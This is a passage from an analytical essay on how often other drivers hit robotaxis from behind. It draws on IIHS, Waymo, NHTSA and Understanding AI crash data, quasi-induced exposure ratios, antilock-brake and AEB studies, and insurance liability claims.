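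So the total number of crashes per mile matters, but the figures that Land Line reports are hard to use. Waymo had about 10 crashes per million miles, compared with 2.2 for the average human driver on similar roads and nearly 14 for drivers working for services such as Uber. If half of Waymo's crashes and a quarter of everyone else's were struck-from-behind crashes, Waymo's vehicles were struck from behind at nine times the rate of the average driver, or 1.4 times the rate of drivers for services such as Uber. Cummings did not rely on these crash rates because the fleets had driven too few miles.

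The automated fleets' crash totals probably also include minor contacts that the totals for human drivers leave out. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles were likely police-reportable. Applying that percentage to Waymo's 10 crashes per million miles gives 2.2, the same rate as the average human driver's. If the rates are equal, doubling the share of crashes in which a vehicle is struck would double how often it is struck per mile, as Cummings wrote.

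But that holds only if rear-end crashes are as serious as the others, and many are very light. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes eight rear-end crashes in which the Waymo had been travelling straight and was stopped or slowing gradually. In six of them, the vehicles collided at less than 6 miles an hour. Excluding minor crashes would probably lower the share of crashes that are rear-end.

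Better data give different results for different fleets. Goodall found that cars in California's early test fleets were struck in a high share of their crashes (73%) and also at a high rate, while Waymo's later driverless cars were struck at a lower rate than human-driven cars. The share Cummings reported is consistent with either a high or a low rate.

Her explanation also goes beyond the evidence. Land Line reports that about half of the crashes involved a car detecting a nonexistent object. About as many were rear-end crashes, so if the two groups mostly overlap, phantom braking contributed to nearly all the rear-end crashes. Yet the eight Waymo collisions from 2020 happened while the car was stopped or slowing for traffic or a traffic control, not for a nonexistent object. NHTSA, which had Cruise's and Zoox's braking data, linked 14 crashes to their cars' braking, while nearly half of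 more than 200 crashes is about 100. Although the two counts cover different periods and NHTSA's excludes Waymo, the difference between them is large.

Most of the federal cases weren't phantom braking in the strict sense. The software detected a real cyclist in Las Vegas and a real motorcyclist in San Francisco, but wrongly predicted what would happen next. A repair that only improved object detection would not have prevented those crashes.

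### How to show that braking caused a crash

A crash report that mentions sudden braking isn't enough to show that the braking caused the crash. The car's log records its speed when it started to brake and how hard it braked, but not whether it needed to brake. To judge that, an investigator has to compare the video with the software's interpretation of the scene. NHTSA asked Zoox for both, starting 30 seconds before each incident, along with the path the software had predicted for each road user and the confidence level of each prediction. If the software predicted that a cyclist would turn into the car's lane and the video shows the cyclist riding straight on, the prediction was wrong, though perhaps reasonable.

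The investigator also needs the follower's speed and distance, which the robotaxi's rear sensors may have recorded. With these, the investigator can simulate the event without the braking. If there was a real hazard, the fair comparison is with the gentlest braking that would have dealt with it. Gentler braking can make a crash less severe even when it would not prevent it. If the driver in the stopping-distance example were only 8 metres behind and the robotaxi braked at 4 m/s² instead of 8, the difference in speed at impact would fall from 11.3 to 4.7 metres per second.

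The simulation's weak point is how it models the person behind, because someone has to assume how quickly that person would have reacted and what they would have done if the car ahead had kept going. The motorcyclist in Las Vegas might have overtaken safely or might have clipped the car anyway. The company usually owns both the recording and the simulator, so an outsider would want to see the result under several assumptions.

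Another approach is to see whether the crashes stop once the software changes. Zoox told NHTSA in early 2025 that neither problem had recurred since 28 April 2024. That is encouraging, but there were few collisions to begin with. If all four fell within the 17 months that NHTSA asked about, and Zoox's mileage stayed the same, nine and a half months without another would happen by chance about one time in ten. Because two crashes in five days prompted the investigation, the crash rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, through regression to the mean.

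## Waymo's driverless cars, 2021 to 2026

NHTSA's investigations found that some robotaxis' braking contributed to crashes, but did not establish how often other drivers hit robotaxis per mile. Calculating that rate requires mileage data, which Waymo publishes in detail and its American competitors mostly don't. Teoh and colleagues' July 2026 study for IIHS and Waymo's own safety data page both use Waymo's mileage to compare its cars with human drivers, and both count crashes regardless of fault.

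### Which crashes a person would have reported

Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed under the Standing General Order for July 2021 to December 2024. Many described the same event, because General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both reported every Cruise crash. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. About a quarter of those happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving the car, or weren't really crashes, such as those in which the arm of a parking gate hit the car.

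That left 736 crashes, each with a description written by the company. The three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, "absent expensive automation sensors and prominent names printed on the sides of vehicles". If two of them agreed, they used that answer, and all three discussed the rest. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. They judged 80 crashes reportable and another 79 possibly reportable. They kept both groups, which makes the automated cars look worse.

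As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked at whether the federal files mentioned police involvement. They did for 68% of the reportable crashes, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest, so the coding put the crashes in a sensible order. These percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes. That is more than the 159 the researchers kept, so the totals don't support their inference from the same figures that they had erred against the automated cars. Police may be more likely to get involved in a minor crash when one of the cars has nobody in it.

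The human benchmark came from police reports in the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, for the years Waymo drove there. It left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. Human drivers covered 222 billion miles and had 4.06 crashes per million miles. Waymo's driverless cars covered 50 million miles and had 64 reportable crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the human rate, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

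Errors in judging the descriptions are unlikely to explain a difference that large. Waymo would have needed 139 more reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude 45% of the 308 crashes they set aside as too minor. If they undercounted Waymo's crashes by as much as the police figures suggest, Waymo's rate was still about 64% lower than the human rate.

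### Striking and struck

For rear-end crashes between two vehicles, Teoh and colleagues give separate rates for the striking vehicle and the struck vehicle. The human rate is the same for both roles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 22 crashes in each role over 50 million miles.

| Waymo's role | Crashes | Expected at human rate | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
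|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking | 2 | 21.7 | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% |
| Struck | 13 | 21.7 | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% |
| Both | 15 | 43.4 | 0.30 | 0.87 | −65% |

An at-fault count would have included little more than the top row. It would have overstated the percentage reduction in rear-end crashes, at 91% instead of 65%. It would also have understated the number of crashes avoided, at about 20 instead of 28, because it would have left out the drop in hits from behind.

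By the replacement formula, swapping a human-driven car for a Waymo removes about 0.57 rear-end crashes per million miles. The invented robotaxi that other drivers hit four times as often added 0.86. Waymo's cars therefore don't add rear-end crashes as that robotaxi did, though it's less clear that other drivers hit them less often than they hit ordinary cars.

Waymo's cars were hit from behind at 0.60 times the human rate, with a confidence interval of 0.35 to 1.03, which just includes equal rates. If the true rates were equal, Waymo would have had 13 or fewer of these crashes about one time in 30. That is decent evidence of a lower rate, but the result depends much more on how crashes were coded than the overall figure does. Nine more reportable hits from behind would have erased the difference, and the researchers excluded 209 of 262 front-to-rear crashes across all companies as too minor.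 If the whole difference in being hit came from chance or coding, Waymo's rear-end rate, counting both striking and being struck, would still be about 45% below the human one, and nearly all of that improvement would come from hitting fewer vehicles from behind.

(Goodall's struck rate for Waymo's earlier test cars in California was 10.4 per million miles, but it included the slightest bumps, so it can't be compared with 0.26.)

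### When the car in front contributed more

Teoh and colleagues also judged whether the automated vehicle was the primary contributor to each crash, whether or not it was the striking vehicle. Across all companies, with and without a supervising driver, there were 53 front-to-rear crashes that were at least possibly police-reportable. The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in three of them (6%), but they judged that it was, or may have been, the primary contributor in seven (13%).

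So in at least four crashes another vehicle hit the automated one, but three safety researchers thought the automated one might have contributed more. Under the presumption that the rear driver is at fault, all four would count against the other drivers. The pattern was reversed in angle crashes, where the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in six of 19 but may have been the primary contributor in only three, as one would expect if other drivers sometimes pulled out in front of it.

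Seven crashes are too few for a precise estimate, and the companies wrote the descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* suggests how much the wording can matter. It used a language model to decide from the descriptions which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the federal record of where the vehicles touched showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other, but the model reached the same answer in only seven. People may be harder to mislead, but 13% is more likely to be too low than too high.

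### Waymo's own figures through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, more than five times as far as in the IIHS study. Waymo says they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer. Loupia (2026) reported in late September, in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, that the company was giving its results as a number of avoided crashes for the first time. The article's headline incorrectly gives the figure as 841 injuries.

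The reduction varies greatly by type of crash.

| Injury crashes | Expected at human rate | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single-vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Secondary, following another collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| All types, including others | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |

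Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, but nearly half of those that Waymo's cars still have.

If human drivers cause about half of their intersection crashes, a car that never made a mistake but reacted to other drivers' mistakes no better than a person would still have had about 200 intersection crashes. Waymo's cars had 15, so they must also avoid many drivers who run red lights or turn across their path. An at-fault count would not include this benefit, because those crashes would have been the other drivers' fault.

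Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, support the same conclusion. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The responding driver can have fewer options, for example when waiting at a red light as another car approaches too fast from behind.

An earlier Waymo paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025. It found the same 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. It did not report a statistically significant reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes, which emerged only with more miles. By the end of 2025, Waymo had counted 57 of these crashes against 102 expected, or 44% fewer. Subtracting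 those from the June 2026 totals leaves 31 against 67 for the first half of 2026, or 54% fewer. The improvement could be chance, but there is no sign that other drivers hit Waymo's cars more often as the fleet grew.

### What a 48% reduction implies about being hit

Waymo's table doesn't show in how many front-to-rear crashes its cars were struck from behind, so the number can only be estimated roughly. About half of the 169 expected crashes, or 85, would have been hits from behind. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes. If its cars were the striking vehicle as rarely as in the IIHS study (two times in 15), other drivers hit them about 76 times, 10% less than expected. If its cars were never the striking vehicle, other drivers hit them 88 times, slightly more than expected.

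On this estimate, Waymo's cars are hit from behind in injury crashes about as often as human-driven cars. The 48% reduction is almost exactly what a fleet would achieve if it never ran into anyone and other drivers hit it at the ordinary rate. The IIHS study's estimate was more favorable, with a 40% lower struck rate, but its confidence interval includes the estimate here.

Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle give a similar result. Waymo had 34 such front-to-rear crashes, against 57 expected at the human rate. Human-driven cars would be the ones hit from behind in about half of those 57, or about 28. If Waymo's cars were the ones hit from behind in nearly all of their 34, their rate of being struck was again close to the human rate or a little above it.

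The airbag figures also show how an at-fault count can leave out crashes. When one car runs into the back of another, usually only the striking car's airbags deploy. Waymo's rate of crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle is 82% below the benchmark, but its rate of deployments in the Waymo itself is 95% below. About two-thirds of human-driven cars in airbag crashes have their own airbags deploy, compared with about one in six Waymos. Counting only the Waymo's own deployments would miss most of the serious crashes in which it is hit from behind.

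### How much depends on unreported crashes

Waymo raises the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports. Without this correction, the expected number of intersection crashes falls from 404 to about 275, but Waymo's 15 crashes are still a 95% reduction. For front-to-rear crashes, the expected number falls from 169 to about 115, so the reduction shrinks from 48% to 23%. Waymo's estimated rate of being struck from behind is then well above the human rate.

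Some correction is surely right, since people do fail to report injury crashes. A sore neck that starts the next morning may be especially likely to go unreported, in which case 32% is too low for rear-end crashes. But nobody has measured the figure separately for rear-end crashes in these cities, and any conclusion about whether other drivers hit Waymo's cars more or less often depends on it. The airbag figures don't have this correction, so they are a useful check, though with only 34 crashes, chance could affect them considerably.

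Waymo's data have contained mistakes, too. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* compared the company's first release, in September 2024, with its federal reports. Waymo had told journalists in advance that there were 16 injury crashes, but its code had skipped those with "moderate" injuries. It corrected the count to 18, and the article eventually counted 22, which reduced the claimed improvement from 73% to 67%. Anyone can find such errors because Waymo publishes the underlying list. Goodall told Understanding AI that Waymo's human benchmarks were "about as good as you can do".

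### Empty cars

A robotaxi driving to a passenger or a charging depot has no one inside to get hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes involved an empty Waymo. Only six of those 31 may have injured anyone, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people on board.

If the empty cars' crashes had been as likely to injure someone as the others, Waymo would have had about 29 possible injury crashes instead of 21. Its rate would have been 66% below the human rate instead of 75% (counting crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes for both). Empty cars therefore account for some of the reduction in injury crashes, but not most of it.

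*Where ADS Crashes Differ* puts the effect at 42%, but it measures the share of crashes that injured someone, not the number of injury crashes per mile. That share was 28% for driverless vehicles and 66% for human-driven ones. Counting only driverless vehicles with people on board raises the driverless share to 44%, which closes 42% of the gap. Trips with passengers may also differ from empty ones in route, speed and time of day, so neither adjustment is exact.

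Waymo answers that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This argument is good for all crashes together and works reasonably well for front-to-rear crashes, where the reductions are 41% and 48%.

An empty car has no occupants who could get whiplash, which is a real benefit, but empty miles also add traffic. Teoh and colleagues point out that if robotaxis increase total driving, the benefit could shrink or reverse. If a robotaxi replaced trips in private cars and drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become about 1.3 per million passenger-carrying miles, still far below the human rate of 3.77. Its front-to-rear rate would rise from 0.32 to 0.65, slightly above the human rate of 0.62. Waymo's actual empty mileage isn't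 public.

### Why other drivers might hit a car less often

A low struck rate might reflect smooth driving, but a car's struck rate also depends on where and when it drives and on who is driving behind it.

Roads are probably the biggest difference. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes (although the limit was unknown for nearly a quarter of theirs). Rear-end crashes on slow streets are milder, so they are less likely to be reportable. But slow streets also tend to have more stop signs and traffic lights, and a car can be hit from behind at each stop. The net effect could be either more or fewer reportable rear-end crashes.

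The human benchmark for San Francisco can depend heavily on which streets it covers. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and comes to 6.71. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure to only about 1.9, whereas in Phoenix the same allowance makes the two benchmarks almost identical. The IIHS study's wider area is probably why it found Waymo's overall crash rate just 35% lower in San Francisco, compared with 76% lower in Phoenix. A benchmark for San Francisco's own streets would make Waymo's struck rate look better than it does in the IIHS study.

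Darkness may also matter, since about 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers' crashes. If that is because Waymo's cars do more of their driving late at night, they spend more time with nobody behind them, but the drivers they meet may be drunk or tired. Neither comparison adjusts for this.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and a commercial fleet presumably keeps its brake lights working, whereas the human benchmark includes cars of every age. Age can distort the comparison in the other direction too, because rear impacts make up a larger share of new cars' crashes, as they did in Kahane and Hertz's Florida data.

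Even if a low struck rate were due entirely to the software, the cars could still sometimes brake needlessly. Suppose smoother stops had cut the ordinary hits from behind in the IIHS study from 22 to 10, and phantom braking had added three. The total would be 13, which was the actual count. The fleet would look 40% better than human drivers, but almost a quarter of the hits would be avoidable.

A better test of driving style would count hits per stop, using only stops where another car was close behind. Waymo's sensors presumably record both the hits and the stops. The company could publish how often its cars stop, how hard they brake and how much room the drivers behind leave, but the data page includes none of this.

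### What the crash reports add

Journalists at the newsletter Understanding AI instead read Waymo's reports of every crash that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and mostly ask whose mistake each crash was. In their 2024 review, other drivers had rear-ended the Waymo in 17 of the 25 most serious crashes. The same was true of at least 26 of 45 crashes in their 2025 review and 48 of 78 in their 2026 review.

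The articles are right that human drivers make most of the mistakes. In the 2024 review, no Waymo had run a red light or rear-ended anyone in a serious crash. This fits the finding by Teoh and colleagues that a Waymo was the striking vehicle in only two crashes in 50 million miles. A regulator can learn from these findings, but not from the overall crash rate, that the reduction in crashes doesn't come with reckless driving by the software. The articles also report Waymo's crash rates, so they don't rely on blame alone.

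Blame alone couldn't show that the cars are safe, because a fleet that other drivers hit twice as often would produce similar reports, only more of them. In the 2026 review, 24 of the 48 hits from behind happened while the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. The driver behind should have expected those stops and is very likely at fault. But human drivers also get hit while stopped at red lights. Determining whether this happens to Waymo more often requires comparing rates, which are roughly equal here.

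The reports are more useful for finding out what still goes wrong. The 2026 article concluded that Waymo's worst mistakes came from stopping in the wrong place. At least one car got hit in a no-stopping zone. Another had stopped because it detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed. A third started to move, then stopped and put on its hazard lights for reasons Waymo didn't explain. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, suggested asking "would a taxi stop here?" as well as whether the stop was legal. His question is closer to one about risk, because drivers have some idea of where taxis stop.

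Other cases are harder to judge. In Phoenix in May 2025, a Waymo braked suddenly for a cat and hit it anyway. Several cars then ran into the Waymo and each other, setting off an airbag. Understanding AI raised the possibility that the Waymo could have seen the cat earlier and stopped more gently, but the crash report didn't contain enough information to tell.

The rear-end figures leave out some of the most serious crashes, because Waymo and IIHS put crashes with motorcyclists in a separate category, even when the motorcyclist hits the robotaxi from behind. In September 2025 a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, was pulling off the road to enter a parking lot when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The rider landed in front of another car and later died in hospital.

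A crash on US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 is missing from Waymo's comparison. A routing error had sent a Waymo onto the freeway, which it wasn't equipped to use, and it stopped in the right lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it safely. After a little over two minutes, an SUV steered around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain.

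Waymo writes on its data page that its results include the risk of its cars stopping unexpectedly, but they do so only when someone hits the stopped car. Nobody touched the Waymo in this crash, so the crash isn't counted, even though Understanding AI regarded the stop as one of the company's biggest mistakes. Only one other crash among the 78 involved no contact with the Waymo, so adding both would barely change the company's crash rate. But a company that wanted to know where its cars put other people at risk would have to look at both.

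The same review found five injury crashes for Zoox between August 2025 and March 2026 and none for Tesla, which removes the descriptions from its public crash reports. IIHS notes that outsiders can't turn such counts into rates without those companies' mileage.

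## Comparing striking and struck vehicles without mileage

When a company doesn't publish its mileage, researchers can still learn something about crash risk from its crash reports alone. They use quasi-induced exposure, which estimates who was on the road by looking at whom careless drivers happened to hit.

Suppose pickups make up 10% of the vehicles that careless drivers run into. If careless drivers hit whatever is near them, pickups are probably about 10% of the traffic. If pickups also make up 15% of the careless drivers' own vehicles, they cause crashes 1.5 times as often as their share of traffic would suggest:

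involvement ratio = group's share of responsible drivers ÷ group's share of blameless drivers

The idea dates from the late 1960s, and researchers now tend to cite Stamatiadis and Deacon's *Quasi-Induced Exposure: Methodology and Insight* (1997). Zhang, Cai and Li (2023) list the method's two assumptions in *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions*. The first is that the responsible driver can be identified. The second is that the blameless drivers are a "random selection of drivers and vehicles on the road", as GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, put it.

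The first assumption is a problem because police tickets are a poor guide to responsibility. Officers rarely ticket a dead driver, for instance, and may be quicker to ticket one with a suspended licence. In rear-end crashes, researchers can avoid this problem by treating the driver of the striking vehicle as responsible and the driver of the struck vehicle as blameless. Since every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one of each, the formula reduces to a group's striking crashes divided by its struck crashes.

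This comparison removes the police officer's opinion but keeps something very like the legal presumption against the rear driver. It treats being hit from behind as bad luck that is equally likely per mile for all vehicles.

### Are the blameless drivers typical?

According to Zhang and colleagues, most tests have supported the second assumption, though a few found that it failed for some road types, regions or injury levels. *Validation of not-at-fault driver representativeness assumption for quasi-induced exposure* (2019) compared blameless drivers in fatal American crashes with drivers federal observers had counted on the road. In crashes of three or more vehicles, the blameless drivers other than the first matched the observed drivers on sex, vehicle type, time and road type, and differed only trivially in age.

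Lenguerrand, Martin and colleagues compared this method with a standard case-control design, using data on 10,748 drivers tested for alcohol and cannabis after fatal crashes in France. Both approaches found that alcohol and cannabis raised the risk of causing a crash, but they were not equivalent, mainly because they sampled different drivers.

Zhang and colleagues examined 114,666 two-vehicle crashes in Michigan in 2014. Heavy vehicles, such as trucks, made up 12% of the blameless vehicles in crashes where the responsible driver had been going too fast, but 4% where the responsible driver had failed to stop in time for the traffic ahead. These percentages can't both be the share of heavy vehicles in the same traffic. The difference is probably partly because speeding crashes happen more on fast roads, where there are more trucks, so each figure could be about right for its own roads. Even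 so, a comparison should stick to one kind of crash.

These tests mostly check whether the blameless drivers have the right mix of ages, sexes and vehicles. For a robotaxi, the worry is that its braking changes how often other drivers hit it, and a matching age distribution doesn't show whether it does.

### One striking crash for every eight struck

Doyeon Jang applied the method to robotaxis in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, published in November 2026. Jang started with 3,773 filings under the Standing General Order and kept only the latest version of each report, which left 3,336. Jang then removed 83 in which the software was not confirmed to be on and 222 in parking lots, and merged filings about the same crash, which left 2,668 incidents. Jang excluded another 218 based on the companies' descriptions, mostly because the software hadn't been driving, leaving 2,450.

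Only 828 of those could go into the comparison with human drivers. The human data come from the Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of police-reported crashes that ends in 2024. Of the 828, 576 involved a vehicle with no driver on board. A stricter definition, which excludes vehicles listed as having a remote operator, leaves 456, all but one of them Waymo's.

Jang then looked at the rear-end crashes that caused a visible injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. Among these, driverless vehicles had a striking-to-struck ratio of 0.121, or about one striking crash for every eight struck. The 95% confidence interval was 0.05 to 0.23, roughly what 7 striking and 58 struck crashes would give. The human ratio was 1.000, as it must be when the group includes everyone.

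Including tows could have distorted the ratio, since in the full set of incidents there were 791 in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle needed a tow. Still, the ratio stayed between 0.077 and 0.150 whichever definition of a serious crash Jang used. It seems secure that driverless cars are rarely the striking vehicle in a rear-end crash, but what this implies about risk is a separate question.

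### A lower ratio can mean more crashes

The method needs no mileage because the miles cancel:

striking crashes ÷ struck crashes = (striking rate × miles) ÷ (struck rate × miles) = striking rate ÷ struck rate

For human drivers as a whole the two rates are equal. Dividing both of the robotaxi's rates by that common human rate gives

ratio = relative striking rate ÷ relative struck rate

where a relative rate of 1 means the same as human drivers. From Waymo's mileage, Teoh and colleagues got relative rates of 0.09 for striking and 0.60 for struck, and 0.09 ÷ 0.60 is 0.15. That is close to Jang's 0.121, as it should be, since both studies use the same federal crash reports.

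If Waymo's cars drove in a way that doubled their struck rate, the ratio would halve to 0.075, so they would look better because they were hit more often. The table compares this case with two other imaginary cars. One is the robotaxi that never strikes anyone but gets hit by other drivers four times as often as an ordinary car does.

| | Relative striking rate | Relative struck rate | Ratio | Change in rear-end crashes |
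|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never strikes, struck four times as often | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | +100% |
| Waymo with double the struck rate | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.075 | −35% |
| Waymo as measured | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.15 | −65% |
| Struck as rarely as Waymo strikes | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 | −91% |

The ratio ranks these four cars in exactly the wrong order. The car that doubles rear-end crashes gets a perfect score, and the one that nearly eliminates them scores no better than a human driver.

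For Waymo, the error goes the other way. Its measured struck rate is below the human one, so a ratio of 0.15 makes its cars look more prone to hitting others than the true figure of 0.09 does. But knowing this requires Waymo's mileage, which makes the ratio unnecessary. For companies that keep their mileage private, the struck rate is unknown. Without Waymo, the dominant company in the data, Jang's ratio is 0.143, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.45, so there are too few crashes to estimate even the ratio precisely.

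### Antilock brakes and the car behind

This has happened with antilock brakes, which keep the wheels turning under hard braking and help most on slippery roads. Evans (1998), in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, compared the 1991 and 1992 versions of seven General Motors models that didn't offer antilock brakes in 1991 but had them as standard in 1992.

On wet roads in Texas, the 1991 cars struck another vehicle from behind 151 times and were struck from behind 108 times, a ratio of 1.40. The 1992 cars struck another vehicle 44 times and were struck 75 times, a ratio of 0.59. After allowing for ordinary differences between the two model years and adding data from four more states, Evans found that antilock brakes cut the ratio by 48%.

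Evans pointed out that the ratio could have fallen because cars with antilock brakes ran into the car ahead less often, because they were hit from behind more often, or both. If only the first had changed, the brakes would have almost halved the risk of running into the car ahead. To separate the two, he used side impacts as a stand-in for mileage, assuming that antilock brakes don't affect how often a car is hit in the side. By this measure, the striking rate had fallen by 32% and the struck rate had risen by 30%, which together account for the whole drop in the ratio (0.68 ÷ 1.30 = 0.52).

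A group of cars with 100 crashes in each role would go from 200 rear-end crashes to 198. The increase in the struck rate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, but it makes sense because a car with antilock brakes can stop shorter on a wet road than the car behind it without them. On dry roads, the ratio showed no sign of changing.

Using side impacts wouldn't make the method work for robotaxis. Antilock brakes change only one thing about a car, but a robotaxi's software changes all of its driving, so it's hard to think of a type of crash it doesn't affect. Waymo's cars, for example, have 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would.

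Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a more reassuring case. For PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), nine carmakers supplied odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles, so quasi-induced exposure could be checked against actual miles. The estimated reduction in striking crashes was 50% using mileage and 48% using quasi-induced exposure. The two estimates were close because the struck rate was only 6% lower for vehicles with AEB, with an interval of 1% to 10%, or −3% to 14% in an analysis that treated each vehicle separately.

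That is also better evidence than Cicchino's earlier finding that other drivers hit cars with warning and AEB 20% more often, because it uses far more vehicles and their real mileage. But it covers only one small SUV and one pickup from each carmaker, and has no information on who was driving or where. It also doesn't carry over to robotaxis, because AEB acts only in rare emergencies, while a robotaxi's software controls every stop.

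The same data raise a doubt about the human ratio of 1. In the PARTS sample, vehicles without AEB had 5,213 striking crashes and 10,502 struck ones, a ratio of 0.50. Vehicles with it had 6,104 and 25,925, a ratio of 0.24. People were driving all of them. They were recent models, and robotaxis are recent models too, so a fair benchmark for a robotaxi may be nearer 0.24 than 1. Jang's 0.121 is about half of that, and the top of its interval almost reaches it. (The PARTS figures aren't limited to serious crashes, so the comparison is rough.)

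### Were the robotaxis stopped unusually often?

Jang acknowledges that abrupt braking could raise the struck rate and make the ratio look better, but argues that there is no sign of this in the data. In several other kinds of crash, the automated vehicle was stationary far more often than a human-driven vehicle in the same position. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, for example, it was stationary in 65% of crashes, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. In rear-end crashes, however, the automated vehicle was stationary no more often than the human-driven vehicle (52% compared with 65%).

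This is weak evidence against the bias, because a car that brakes too hard may still be moving when the car behind reaches it. If drivers were hitting robotaxis that were still slowing down, the share of crashes with a stationary robotaxi would go down, and 52% is lower than 65%.

The share of struck crashes in which the car was stationary can also stay the same while the struck rate climbs. Suppose other drivers hit human-driven cars once per million miles, 0.65 times while stopped and 0.35 while moving. If they hit a robotaxi 1.04 times while stopped and 0.96 while moving over the same distance, its struck rate would be twice as high, and it would be stationary in 52% of those crashes. Data on antilock cars make this plausible. Evans found that the ratio of striking to struck crashes on wet roads fell by 56% when the car in front had stopped and by 57% when both cars were moving. He also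 noted that a car that brakes harder spends longer standing still, when another car can hit it. If hard braking adds crashes both while the car is stopped and while it is moving, the stationary share needn't change much.

Jang's figure for human drivers is also uncertain. In Goodall's study of California's test fleets, the automated cars were stationary in 51% of the crashes in which another driver hit them from behind, almost the same as Jang's 52%. But the human drivers in Goodall's instrumented cars were stationary in only 17% of such crashes, compared with 65% in Jang's police data. Goodall counted minor bumps and Jang did not, and a police officer may well write "stopped" for a car that was just coming to a halt. Robotaxis look unusually prone to being hit while stopped against Goodall's human figure, but unusually unlikely to be against Jang's. Jang's check therefore doesn't rule out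 the bias, although Waymo's mileage gives a decent reason to think it is small for Waymo.

### Who writes the account

The ratio also depends on knowing which vehicle struck the other, and the robotaxi's operator writes the crash description. Jang used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read these descriptions. Although it was instructed to go by how the vehicles touched and ignore fault, it recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle struck the other.

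In the model's classifications, the share of crashes in which the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle fell from 10.7% to 4.1%. Jang therefore calculated the ratio of 0.121 from the contact areas that companies record in a separate part of the federal form.

The model's overall accuracy on this question was 87%. If the automated vehicle is the striking one in about a tenth of crashes, always answering "struck" would be more accurate, at about 90%.

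Jang's explanation is that the model drifted towards the companies' framing, which is probably a large part of the reason. The instructions may also have contributed, because they defined a struck vehicle as one that was "stationary or lawfully-proceeding" when the other made contact, which made the classification depend partly on fault. The contact areas may have contributed too, since a robotaxi with a damaged front could have been standing still when someone reversed into it. The companies also fill in that part of the form, though it leaves less room for persuasion than a paragraph of prose.

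Some descriptions leave out facts that the same company recorded elsewhere on the form. Jang asked the model whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Any injury, airbag deployment or police attendance was enough for a yes. The model's answer was no for 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag had gone off, and none of those 20 descriptions mentioned the airbag. The answer was also no for 240 of 512 crashes in which the form named a police agency, and 237 of those descriptions didn't mention the police. A company may leave out a fact because it has already ticked a box for it, so the omission isn't necessarily concealment. But anyone who judges severity from the descriptions alone will count too few serious crashes.

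The model's answer also changed in 14% of the tests when Jang changed only the company's name in a description. Human readers may be more consistent. Teoh and colleagues also treated any airbag deployment noted in the federal data as reportable, which closes that gap. But they too relied largely on the company's account of how hard the impact was and what the robotaxi was doing just before it.

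## Insurance claims and truck safety records that leave out crashes without fault

Robotaxi companies write the crash descriptions that NHTSA publishes, but third-party liability claims come from other people, who ask a company's insurer to pay for an injury or damaged property. Claims are therefore a useful check on the companies' accounts. They also sort crashes by legal fault, because the insurer owes money only if its customer was to blame. American regulators similarly let trucking companies exclude from their safety scores crashes they could not have prevented.

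### Who claims against whom

Suppose a driver runs into the back of a stopped car. The stopped car's owner sends the repair bill to the other driver's insurer, which records a liability claim. The driver who ran into the car can claim for their own repairs only on their collision cover, if they have any, and that isn't a liability claim. The crash involved two vehicles, but only the rear one has a liability claim against it.

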